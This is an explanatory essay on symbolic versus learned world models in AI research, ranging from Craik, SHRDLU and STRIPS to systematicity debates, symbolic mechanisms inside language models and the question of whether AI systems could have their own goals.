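# Symbolic world models and learned representations as routes to artificial general intelligence, and whether either could give a system its own goals

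## Two ways of giving a machine knowledge of the world

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for a computer system with abilities as broad as a person's. Most researchers who want to build one agree that it needs knowledge of how the world works, but they disagree about where that knowledge should come from. In the symbolic approach, the system applies rules to facts, formulas and lines of code that people can read and, for most of the field's history, also had to write. In the learned approach, designers train a neural network on many examples and let the training produce whatever internal states the task requires. Researchers on both sides use "world model" to mean an internal structure that predicts how the environment will change, including in response to the system's own actions.

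A second question is whether either kind of system could have goals of its own, rather than those of its designer or user.

### Craik's small-scale model

The idea of a world model is older than the field of artificial intelligence. Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thinking is a kind of modelling. He spent the Second World War studying how people cope with military control panels and cockpits, according to the Science Museum Group's *Craik, Kenneth James William 1914 - 1945*.

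Craik divided the process into three steps. An engineer designing a bridge translates the bridge and its load into words and numbers, reasons from those symbols to further symbols, and translates the result back into a claim about the world, such as that the bridge will bear a train. Nobody has to build a series of bridges to see which ones collapse. Craik pointed out that machines could already do something similar. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of different frequencies so that its output rises and falls almost as the water does. It is a model because it works the same way as the tide in the respects that matter to the user, and using it is cheaper and quicker than waiting for the tide. Craik added that any such model must break down at some point, since it differs from the thing it imitates.

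Craik then applied this to the brain. An organism that carries a small-scale model of reality and of its own possible actions can "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them", and react to situations before they arise. He offered this as a hypothesis and called the physiological evidence for it scanty. He also used the word "symbol" broadly, to cover words, the positions of gears and patterns of nerve activity, so his proposal supports neither of the two later approaches over the other.

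### SHRDLU's block world

The standard early example of the symbolic approach is SHRDLU, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Winograd (1971) presented it in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* as a system that could converse in ordinary English about a simple robot and its toys. The robot existed only as a picture on a television screen. It had one arm, and its world consisted of a table, a box, and some coloured blocks and pyramids.

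Winograd (1973) explained how the program worked in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*. The program stored the current state of the block world in a database of short facts such as (IS B1 BLOCK), (COLOR-OF B1 RED) and (SUPPORT B1 B2), which record that object B1 is a block, that it is red, and that object B2 rests on it. It stored its knowledge of how to change that state in procedures. The procedure for clearing the top of an object checked whether the object supported anything, got rid of whatever it found, and checked again until nothing was left. Procedures could call each other. If the hand was holding B2 when the program was told to grasp B1, the program set itself the subgoal of getting rid of B2, then of putting B2 on the table, then of moving the hand to particular coordinates.

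Because its pieces were separate and could be combined, the program could do things Winograd had not written routines for. A user defined a "steeple" as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, then asked for one. The program worked out a plan from the definition, cleared the cubes it needed and built the steeple.

In another exchange from the same conversation, the user asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid. The scene contained no example, so the program replied that it did not know. The user then told it to stack two pyramids, and it tried and failed. The program's procedures determined what it could stack, but it could not inspect them.

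Winograd limited his program to what he called "a tiny bit of the world" because he thought it would be foolish, at that stage, to try to give a program everything a person brings to a conversation. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts that handcrafted models of this sort could not cope with more realistic settings. By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on world models altogether.

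### A network that learned two family trees

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each signal it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the total to produce its own signal. Some units receive the input, some produce the output, and those in between are called hidden units. Nobody specifies what the hidden units should represent.

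Training means adjusting the weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the method that most later work builds on. The network receives an input and produces an output, and the procedure measures how far that output y lies from the desired output d. Over all output units and all training examples the total error is

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

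The procedure then works backwards from the output layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would change E. It moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

Here ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats this many times.

One of their demonstrations used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. The relationships among them make up 104 facts, such as who Colin's aunts are. The network received a person and a relationship and had to name the other person. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated anyone's age, nationality or parentage. Rumelhart and his co-authors trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through the set 1,500 times. It then answered the remaining four correctly.

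Four facts are a very small test. The more interesting result came from inspecting the weights, which showed that the network had learned structure nobody had programmed into it. One hidden unit distinguished English people from Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so an English person and the corresponding Italian had similar internal codes, and what the network learned about one tree carried over to the other.

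The family-tree network shows that reducing error on examples can be enough to produce useful internal representations, though it is not a world model in the sense used above, because nothing in its small world ever changes. Its representations were also harder to understand than SHRDLU's. A programmer can change the colour of a block in SHRDLU's world by editing one line, but Rumelhart and colleagues had to study the pattern of weights to find out what their network had represented, even after adjusting the training to make those weights easier to interpret.

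### Language models, rewards and agents

A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something and receives a number called the reward. Training strengthens the behaviours that led to high rewards and weakens those that led to low ones, so nobody has to supply the correct output.

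An agent is a system that acts, observes the result and acts again. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes this loop with two expressions, given here in slightly shortened notation:

s′ ~ p(· | s, a, e)

a ~ π(· | h, g)

In the first expression, the next state of the world, s′, depends on the present state s, the agent's action a and the environment e. An agent has a predictive world model if it has some usable estimate of this relation. The second expression is the agent's policy, the rule for picking an action given the task g and the history h of what the agent has seen and done. The symbol "~" means that the outcome may be partly random.

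Zhu suggests that language models may acquire some knowledge of the first kind as a by-product, because the text they learn from often describes actions and their consequences. How much they acquire is one of the main disagreements between supporters of the two approaches.

### What "general" means

No definition of AGI is generally accepted. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes puzzle and game benchmarks for AI, quotes one popular definition in *ARC-AGI Series*, "a system that can automate the majority of economically valuable work", but rejects it as a measure of intelligence. It argues that developers can produce high skill at known tasks with enough training data, so such skill is little evidence of how the system would handle a task that nobody had prepared it for.

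The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to learn every skill that people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do. The benchmark of the same name measures efficiency by counting the actions a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game on first encounter and comparing that count with human players' results.

A system trained on vast amounts of data about most office jobs might meet the economic definition but not ARC Prize's, while a very quick learner that had not yet been taught any trade might meet only ARC Prize's. Some researchers avoid the term "artificial general intelligence". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, prefers "advanced machine intelligence" because he considers human intelligence itself quite specialised, according to Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. "General-purpose AI" is a much weaker term. The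 *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, which plainly includes existing chatbots.

### Who holds what in 2026

Almost nobody now argues for symbols alone. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program built to solve ARC Prize's puzzles without a neural network, but even Case and Danger say the field should not return to purely symbolic AI. They combined their program with another team's neural network and got a better result than either achieved alone.

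The best-known advocate of such combinations, called neurosymbolic systems, is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize reported that the model wrote compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games while playing them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic world models. He also wrote that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and he disputed a claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that the model amounted to AGI, though that disagreement is presumably partly about how to define AGI.

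LeCun wants world models that are learned, but not by language models. He left Meta, where he had led AI research for 12 years, and founded the company AMI with a reported $1 billion in initial funding. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports him telling a Paris conference in July that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. He argues this partly by comparing amounts of data. In an earlier talk, reported by Brodsky, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest language models take in from text. He concluded that training on text alone would never reach human-level intelligence. The comparison shows that vision supplies a lot of data, but it does not by itself show that text lacks the information a system needs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had a different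 complaint, telling Brodsky that AI had been using world models since the 1950s.

The large laboratories have mostly bet on scale. In 2025, Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected a world model to form on its own inside a network given enough text, video and simulation. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, enlarging the training runs was the dominant approach from 2019 to 2024. Models that reason at length before answering came next, and these made possible agents that write software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In spring 2026, ARC Prize argued that such systems could automate a field only if they already had broad knowledge of it and could check their answers exactly.

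The positions overlap more than they appear to in public arguments. Marcus's favourite evidence for symbolic world models comes from a laboratory that backs scaling, and a trained network wrote the symbols.

### Knowing the world and wanting something in it

These positions explain little about goals. Craik's organism tries out alternatives in its model and concludes which is best, but the model only predicts the consequences of each action, so something else has to rank them. Craik touched on a possible source of this ranking when he remarked that natural selection favours organisms whose nervous activity tends to preserve them. A machine does not undergo such selection unless someone arranges it.

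SHRDLU's goals are easy to trace to its user. When the user asked why the program had picked up a green pyramid, and kept asking why, its answers were, in order, to get rid of the pyramid, to clear a red cube, to put that cube on a green one, to build a stack, and finally "because you asked me to". Each answer came from one step further up the program's record of goals and subgoals, and the user's request was at the top.

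Zhu's notation expresses the same point in general form. The task g appears in the policy but not in the expression for how the world changes. An accurate model of a kitchen would be equally useful to an agent tasked with cleaning it and one tasked with wrecking it. Zhu assumes that somebody supplies both the task and the reward, and treats the choice of reward as an engineering problem. On this view, a better world model makes an agent more effective at pursuing g but does not change g. In practice the separation may be less clean, because a single network can hold knowledge and aims in the same weights.

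*ARC-AGI-3* also lists modelling and goal-setting as separate abilities. Players of its games receive no instructions and must work out what counts as winning. This does test autonomy, but the designers fixed the winning condition when they wrote each game, so a successful player discovers a goal that already existed.

Trained networks are a harder case than SHRDLU. A trained network does not necessarily pursue the reward that shaped it, and if it has aims, nobody wrote them. Whether that would make them the system's own depends on which of several competing accounts of ownership one accepts.

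## What makes a representation symbolic or explicit

Marcus and supporters of scaling can both claim GPT-6 Astra's game descriptions as a success because people use "symbolic" to mean several properties, and a system can have one without the others.

### Newell and Simon's definition

Newell and Simon, two founders of AI research, gave the most exact definition in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). A symbol is a physical pattern. Symbols form expressions by standing in some physical relation, such as being next to each other, and the machine runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. In SHRDLU's database, for example, B1 and RED are symbols, and (COLOR-OF B1 RED) is an expression.

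An expression *designates* an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out, as a computer does when it runs a stored program.

Newell and Simon added five conditions:

1. A symbol may designate any expression whatsoever.
2. Every process the machine can perform has some expression that designates it.
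3. The machine has processes that can create any expression and change it in any way.
4. Expressions stay as they are until something changes or deletes them.
5. The number of expressions the machine can hold has essentially no limit.

General-purpose computers come close to meeting all five conditions. The physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" meant that any generally intelligent system, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" meant that a large enough symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence, which is a much weaker claim than saying every computer is already generally intelligent. Newell and Simon presented this as an empirical hypothesis that might be false, and compared it to the doctrine that all living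 things consist of cells.

Symbols can meet the definition even if no person wrote them or can read them. People associate symbols with human authorship and readability because of the programs of the period, such as planners that search through descriptions of possible future states. Programmers wrote those descriptions in words they could read.

### Origin, format and separability

Origin is a matter of history: either a person wrote the representation or a training process produced it.

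A representation's format is how its parts fit together. A discrete, combinable representation consists of tokens that keep their identity when the system rearranges them, as words do in a sentence. A distributed representation encodes information as a pattern across many numbers, each of which contributes to many pieces of information.

The words "explicit" and "implicit" usually describe whether a world model is separable from the rest of the system. An explicit world model is a separate part of the system that a person or another program can read, run and edit by itself. An implicit world model is predictive knowledge spread through a network or its behaviour, with no separate part that holds it.

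| System | Origin | Format | Separate part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRDLU's database | Written by hand | Discrete, combinable | Yes |
| Decision tree fitted to data | Learned | Discrete | Yes |
| Network that does long addition | Learned | Distributed, perhaps with discrete states | No |
| Python simulator written by a language model | Written by a learned system | Discrete, combinable | Yes |

A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction. To fit one to a bank's past loans, an algorithm tries many possible questions, keeps the one that best separates repaid loans from unpaid ones, and repeats the procedure within each group. A loan officer could read and change the resulting rules, though nobody wrote them. The tree is still not a physical symbol system, because it cannot build new expressions. A tree with 50,000 questions is also a separate part of the system,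 but it is too large for anyone to understand as a whole.

Long addition is harder to classify. A child adding two long numbers works column by column, carrying either 0 or 1 to the next, so the method relies on a discrete state. A network that learns from examples of sums has no place set aside for the carry, but it may develop something similar. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work by Chen and colleagues, who found what they called implicit discrete state representations inside language models solving multi-digit arithmetic. If they are right, the network's format is partly discrete, but a researcher still has to search thousands of numbers to find the relevant states.

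The Python simulator is a programmatic world model, meaning an explicit world model written as runnable code. Its format is symbolic, and it is learned in the loose sense that a trained network wrote it. It is the agent's world model if the agent runs the code to compare possible actions. If the agent writes the file and then ignores it, the file is only output, and any predictive knowledge that guides the agent is still in the network's weights.

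### The systematicity argument

The best-known argument that minds need combinable symbols came soon after the family-tree network. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn directed it against connectionism, the view that networks of simple units are the right model of the mind. The argument of Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, has four steps:

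1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. Combinable symbols explain this. If the first thought consists of parts for John, loving and Mary in a certain arrangement, then a mind that can form it already has everything it needs for the second.
3. A network without such symbols does not explain it. Its designer could give it a unit for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John", and if it learns, what it learns depends on the statistics of its training.
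4. A network could have states with parts, and operations that respond to how the parts are arranged. But then it merely implements a symbol system, as transistors do, and the symbols do the explaining.

In *Systematicity redux*, the conclusion is that connectionism either cannot explain systematicity, and is therefore inadequate, or explains it by implementing a "language of thought", and is therefore not an alternative to one.

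Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can implement symbol systems. They were arguing against a theory of the mind, so their argument matters less to engineers than it may seem. An engineer who only wants a network to reason well can accept that it implements symbols and keep training it.

They also argued from productivity, the ability to form an unlimited number of new thoughts. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can get more memory by adding tape without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes how it computes. A modern language model that writes out its working and reads it back is less vulnerable to this objection, because the text serves as memory outside the weights.

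*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes two criticisms of the argument's premises. Some critics built specialised networks that were more systematic than the argument allowed, and others pointed out that people are less systematic than it assumes. But ordinary networks did have the weakness, often failing on new combinations of familiar parts even when researchers trained them on perfectly regular data.

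In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported a way round this in *Nature*. They used meta-learning, which means training a network on a long series of small learning problems instead of one large one. The problems used invented languages whose words combined by rules, and each came with a few worked examples and some new cases to solve. Because the problems kept changing, the network had to learn to work out how words combine. According to Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, networks trained this way could handle familiar words in new combinations, and they matched the variety in people's answers, including mistakes, better than purely symbolic models did.

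The experiment undermines the idea that ordinary networks cannot become systematic. But a rule-based system generated the practice problems, so we still need to explain where systematicity comes from. Griffiths and colleagues make the same point about language models, which train on natural language, computer code and mathematics. They conclude that symbolic systems describe the problems minds and networks have to solve, even if neither solves them by manipulating symbols internally.

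### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, a connectionist cognitive scientist, objected to the word "merely" in the fourth step. He argued that a network can have states with combinable parts while only approximating a symbol system. He also worked out a scheme for what such states could look like. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which Smolensky co-wrote, explains and tests that scheme.

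The difficulty is one of order. Suppose a network represents each word as a list of numbers and a sentence as the sum of its words. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" then have the same sum. Smolensky's solution was to give each position in the sentence, or role, its own list of numbers, and to multiply each word by its role before adding:

E = Σ f ⊗ r

Here f is the list for a word, r is the list for its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. Take John as (1, 2) and Mary as (3, 1), with (1, 1) for the one who loves and (1, −1) for the one who is loved. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, the results are two small grids, written here row by row:

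John loves Mary: [4, −2] [3, 1]

Mary loves John: [4, 2] [3, −1]

Every number in the first grid depends on both people, so none of them stands for John alone. But we can easily recover John's list, 1 and 2, by adding the numbers in each row and halving the totals. The format distinction is therefore less clear than it first appears, since a representation can be spread over many numbers and still be combinable.

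McCoy and colleagues tested whether trained networks use this kind of structure without being designed to. They fitted a version of the formula to a network's internal activity, replaced that activity with the formula's output, and checked whether the network still gave the right answer. Ten networks trained to reverse lists of letters did so at least 99.98% of the time, provided the roles recorded each letter's distance from both ends of the list.

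The researchers found similar structure in seven language models and then studied one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. Replacing its representations of the input reduced accuracy by at most 2.36% on any task. They could also edit parts of a representation. For example, they edited the model's representation of "The economists stopped the polite tourists" to move "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model answered as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the intended change occurred about 90% of the time.

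The remaining 10% is part of their case that Smolensky was right and the network is only approximately symbolic. More direct support comes from a second network, which they trained to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's encoding of the full stop at its end. The second network succeeded 71% of the time with encodings from the middle of GPT-OSS, and 96% of the time with the formula's tidier version of the same encodings, although it had never seen the formula's output in training.

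Defenders of Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply that an imperfect implementation is still an implementation. The strength of that reply depends on whether the imperfections are useful, for example in helping with the vaguer parts of language, and McCoy and colleagues leave that open. They also chose the candidate roles themselves and used quite simple inputs, so their results do not show that all of a language model's knowledge has this form. A network whose representations have parts can still fail on new combinations. In an earlier experiment they cite, networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made errors when it was the object.

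### Variables inside language models

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for the steps a language model takes to apply an abstract rule. Each problem used random tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB. A model might see "tor bim tor", then "kel fas kel", then "wug nop", and have to continue with "wug". Because the tokens are arbitrary, remembering which words usually go together doesn't help. Meta's open model Llama-3.1 70B gave the right answer 95% of the time after two examples.

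Language models are almost all transformers, networks built in layers that contain attention heads. A head moves information from one position in the text to another. Yang and colleagues identified three groups of heads, which work in sequence:

- In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the tokens in each example and mark each one as an A or a B.
- In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the pattern of As and Bs to predict which should come next.
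- In the later layers, *retrieval heads* find the token that currently has that role, here "wug", and output it.

To test this, Yang and colleagues made pairs of prompts in which the same token played A in one and B in the other. When they copied the activity of the relevant heads from one run into the other, the model's answer shifted as expected from the change of role. They also found that the probability of the right answer fell rapidly to zero as they switched off the heads they had identified, whereas switching off other heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost none were left.

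The study covered three tasks and 13 models from four families. The evidence was strong in three families and equivocal in the oldest, GPT-2. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) traced the same three stages in three model families and found that the stages were already at work well before the models answered accurately.

The A and B inside the model resemble variables in algebra because their representation stays largely the same whichever tokens fill the roles, and because they work as pointers to content stored elsewhere. The heads also carry some trace of the particular token, so the resemblance is imperfect. Yang and colleagues suggest that this trace might explain why language models, like people, reason differently about the same logical problem when its subject matter changes.

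These variables are learned and have a fairly symbolic format, but they are not a separate part of the model that anyone can simply read. They also fall well short of Newell and Simon's full definition, because nobody has shown that a model can use them to create and modify arbitrary expressions. The evidence is consistent with the claim that general intelligence requires symbols, but it comes from only a handful of tasks, which is too few to establish the claim.

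### LeCun and Browning against Marcus

In a 2022 exchange in the magazine *Noema*, Browning and LeCun wrote in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* that everyone in deep learning accepts that human-like AI must manipulate symbols. In their view, the disagreement is over whether designers have to build in this ability or a network can learn it. They reserved the word "hybrid" for systems with a symbolic component that is not differentiable, which means that backpropagation cannot calculate how to adjust it. They thought that forcing all reasoning through such a component would create a needless bottleneck.

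In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus replied that they had confused how a system arises with how it works. He wrote that any system that uses both symbols and neural networks is a hybrid, and that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He added that he had never said symbol use could not be learned, only that he thought it unlikely.

Both sides agreed that a human-like system must be able to handle discrete, combinable symbols. They disagreed mainly about where that ability comes from, specifically how much structure must be in place before learning starts. Their dispute over the word "hybrid" was mostly about definitions, because Browning and LeCun used it to imply something about where the symbols come from and whether the symbolic part is separable, while Marcus did not.

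Later evidence counts against part of each side's position. Browning and LeCun doubted that the lists of numbers inside networks should count as discrete symbols, and said that deep learning aims at symbol-using behaviour rather than symbols inside the machine. The findings of McCoy and colleagues and Yang and colleagues suggest that the behaviour often comes with something symbol-like inside. Marcus held that the deep learning systems of 2022 neither start with symbolic machinery nor reliably acquire it. But language models now use learned variables to pass tests on patterns such as ABA and ABB, the kind of test Marcus used to argue that infants process symbols.

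In an experiment that bears on how much has to be built in, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. They then replaced the internal code for one role with the code for the other and measured the "flip rate", or how often the network switched to the answer the opposite rule would give. A high flip rate indicates that the network is using abstract roles.

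The flip rate was near zero with 200 different training examples and reached 100% at 100,000. Variety also mattered. When every token always appeared in the same role during training, the flip rate dropped from 98% to almost zero, though the networks still answered ordinary test problems correctly. They had learned which tokens were As and which were Bs, and the networks with a small vocabulary failed when the researchers reversed the roles.

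The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of transformers that seemed useful for handling symbols, but the flip rate stayed at about 90% or above. A plain network with no attention heads reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as much training as a transformer to master the task. The experiment is limited because these small networks developed the symbol abstraction step but not the other two steps seen in large language models, and they applied the rule differently.

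So innate symbol manipulation, Marcus's stronger candidate for what must be built in, seems unnecessary for this kind of symbol use. His argument from efficiency holds up better. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person needs 10 million to 100 million words to learn a language, compared with trillions for a large language model, and models trained on human-sized amounts do much worse. Built-in structure might close some of that gap.

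### Symbol grounding

A representation can have combinable parts without referring to anything. Newell and Simon recalled that modern logic made its first progress by treating proofs as a game played with meaningless tokens. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the tokens in a computer could come to mean something to the computer, rather than only to the people using it. He called this the symbol grounding problem.

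Harnad's example was a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. He proposed that a system must connect some of its symbols to the world through the senses, by learning to recognise the things they name. It can then define other symbols by combining these. For example, a system that can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a description alone that a zebra is a striped horse. He thought neural networks were good candidates for learning the sensory categories, so his solution was a hybrid of symbols and neural networks.

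A network trained only on text seems to be in the position of the person with the dictionary, since it learns how tokens relate to other tokens. Its distributed format does not help, because learned representations need a link to the world just as hand-written symbols do.

One reply is that people wrote the text in response to the world, so patterns among words partly match patterns among things. Networks trained only on lists of moves in a board game can come to represent the state of the board, which shows that text can carry a good deal of structure. A sceptic can still say that matching structure is not reference, because the same pattern of relations could fit some other set of things equally well.

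Newell and Simon's notion of designation sets a less demanding test, requiring only that the representation give the system access to the object. Whether a language model's representations pass depends on what they represent. The variable A in a language model designates a token in its prompt, which the model can find and copy. A model that writes and runs code has similar access to the program, but a text-only model has no such access to the taste of lemons.

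Many current systems also take in images, and some control software or robots, so the dictionary comparison applies to them less and less. An agent that reads a thermometer and turns on the heating has a representation of temperature that designates something outside the computer. Harnad's question about what the tokens mean to the machine itself remains. Philosophers discuss it as the difference between original and derived intentionality.

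## How symbolic world models work and where they fail

A symbolic world model can predict and plan whether or not its tokens mean anything to the machine. It needs a way to represent states of the world and rules that turn one state into the next. The planner STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver) established the standard way to do both. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) designed it for a robot that moved around and pushed boxes, but a simpler example with three blocks is enough to show how it works.

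### Planning with three blocks

Suppose a table has three numbered spots, each with room for one block or one stack. Block A is on spot 1 with block C on top of it, block B is on spot 2, and spot 3 is empty. The program stores this state as six facts:

ON(A, 1), ON(C, A), ON(B, 2), CLEAR(C), CLEAR(B), CLEAR(3)

It has one action, which moves block x from y to z:

- **Preconditions:** ON(x, y), CLEAR(x), CLEAR(z), and x and z are different
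- **Delete:** ON(x, y), CLEAR(z)
- **Add:** ON(x, z), CLEAR(y)

Fikes and Nilsson (1971) described a robot's push action by its preconditions, deletions and additions. A program may apply the action whenever the preconditions hold. It then removes the deletions from its list of facts and adds the additions.

Now a user asks for A on top of B, which is the goal ON(A, B). The planner starts from this goal, which is not yet on the list of facts. The action move(A, 1, B) would add it, but only three of the action's four preconditions hold. The fourth, CLEAR(A), is false because C is on top of A. CLEAR(A) becomes a subgoal, which the planner can achieve by moving C to B or to spot 3. Moving C to B would delete CLEAR(B), which move(A, 1, B) needs, so the shortest plan moves C to spot 3.

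| | Start | After move(C, A, 3) | After move(A, 1, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is on | 1 | 1 | B |
| B is on | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C is on | A | 3 | 3 |
| Clear | B, C, 3 | A, B, C | A, C, 1 |

So far the planner has only edited lists, without moving any blocks, much as Craik's organism tries out alternatives in its head. The robot can now carry out the two moves. The planner could use the same facts and the same action to plan any other arrangement a user asks for.

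Fikes and Nilsson used "world model" to mean only the list of facts. Here it also includes the description of the action, because nothing can be predicted from the facts alone.

### The frame problem

A program that reasons strictly by logic cannot assume that block B stays on spot 2 while block C moves, obvious as that seems. Shortly before STRIPS, Cordell Green built a planner that labelled every fact with the state it belonged to. From a rule for moving C, such a planner can prove that C is on spot 3 in the new state, but not where B is. Its designer has to add a rule that moving one block leaves the others in place, another that moving a block leaves its colour unchanged, and so on. Nilsson and Fikes pointed out that the planner may then have to prove, after every step, that each object it needs is still where it was.

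McCarthy and Hayes introduced the frame problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), while trying to work out how a program could infer what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* (2004) defines it as the challenge of representing the effects of an action in logic without also representing a large number of obvious non-effects. According to the same entry, a designer needs almost M × N extra rules for M actions and N properties. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties to track would need nearly 100,000 of these rules, each stating that a particular action does not change a particular property.

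STRIPS specifies only what an action changes and treats everything else as staying the same. It makes these changes by directly editing its list of statements about the world, without logical deduction, and uses proof only for questions about a single state, such as whether the goal holds in it.

Facts derived from other facts can become false when those other facts change. Suppose the list also contained ABOVE(C, 1), which the program had worked out from ON(C, A) and ON(A, 1). Moving C to spot 3 would make ABOVE(C, 1) false but leave it on the list. Fikes and Nilsson dealt with this by recording the basic facts that each derived fact depended on, so that the program removed the derived fact when it removed any of them.

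Logicians later found ways to express the same default in logic, as the common sense law of inertia, under which a property stays as it is unless there is evidence that it changed. This requires a non-monotonic logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. McCarthy (1985) agreed that this had "essentially solved" the frame problem proper, and wanted a different name for the more general problem that people had begun to discuss under the same name.

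The general problem is how to decide what is relevant. Chow (2013) describes it as the problem of limiting the information a cognitive system considers, and adds that the variety of interpretations has confused the debate. A person moving block C does not think about its colour or the day of the week, but would probably notice if the block were wet or the table sloped. The STRIPS planner would ignore both the day of the week and the slope, only because nobody put them on the list.

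Adding every such fact would not help much. The delete lists would still work, but a program could not use them to decide which of a million facts to look at before moving a block, and a sensible agent avoids checking each one for relevance. In the blocks example, the person who chose the six facts solved the relevance problem before the program started.

### Why hand-written knowledge stayed brittle

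Small omissions in a hand-written model can have absurd results. If the model leaves out the condition that x and z are different, the program may put C on top of itself. C is clear, so it qualifies as a place to put a block, and the action then adds CLEAR(A). The planner can now move A onto B and report a valid two-step plan. This condition is easy to leave out because people don't need to be told that a block cannot rest on itself.

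Larger worlds also make planning harder. Three blocks on three spots can form 60 arrangements, and ten blocks on the same spots can form almost 240 million. The computer scientist Jarek Gryz describes a second, subtler difficulty. Playing checkers or diagnosing infections requires only knowledge of that subject, but holding a conversation or shopping for groceries requires common sense about almost anything.

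Cyc was the largest attempt to write that common sense down. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984, and his staff entered everyday knowledge by hand in a formal language. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. The eventual total was about 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, according to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project. Cyc found some commercial and government users. Lenat had hoped it would eventually know enough to learn the rest mainly by reading, but it never reached that stage.

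Cyc ended up with over a hundred times as many rules as Lenat had planned and was still incomplete, which suggests that there is no clear point at which a set of common-sense rules is finished. This does not show that symbolic models must be brittle, because Cyc's knowledge was both symbolic and typed in by people, and a system can have either feature without the other.

### Learning the rules from experience

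A program can instead learn its rules from records of what happened. Suppose a learner has a record of the blocks before and after C moved to spot 3, and its first guess at a rule deletes ON(x, y) and adds ON(x, z). Running this rule on the first state correctly puts C on spot 3. But the record also shows that A became clear and spot 3 stopped being clear. The rule predicted neither change, so the learner needs to add both to it.

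Earlier systems searched for such rules in small, specially designed languages. Language models made it practical to search in an ordinary programming language, since they can write plausible code at the first attempt and often correct it when given an example that it gets wrong. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built an agent that works as follows:

1. The agent takes at least ten actions, at random, and records each transition: the state, the action, the next state, the reward, and whether the episode ended.
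2. GPT-4 receives a sample of these records and writes two Python functions. One predicts the next state, and the other predicts the reward for a given goal.
3. The agent runs the functions on all the records, which they must reproduce exactly.
4. If they fail, GPT-4 receives the code with some of the failed cases and repairs it. A search procedure picks which draft to repair next, favouring drafts that explain more of the records and drafts it has seldom tried to repair.
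5. A planner uses the finished functions to choose actions. If a new transition contradicts the code, the agent returns to step 4.

A Python function that copies the state and edits a few fields automatically follows the STRIPS assumption, because every field it does not edit stays the same.

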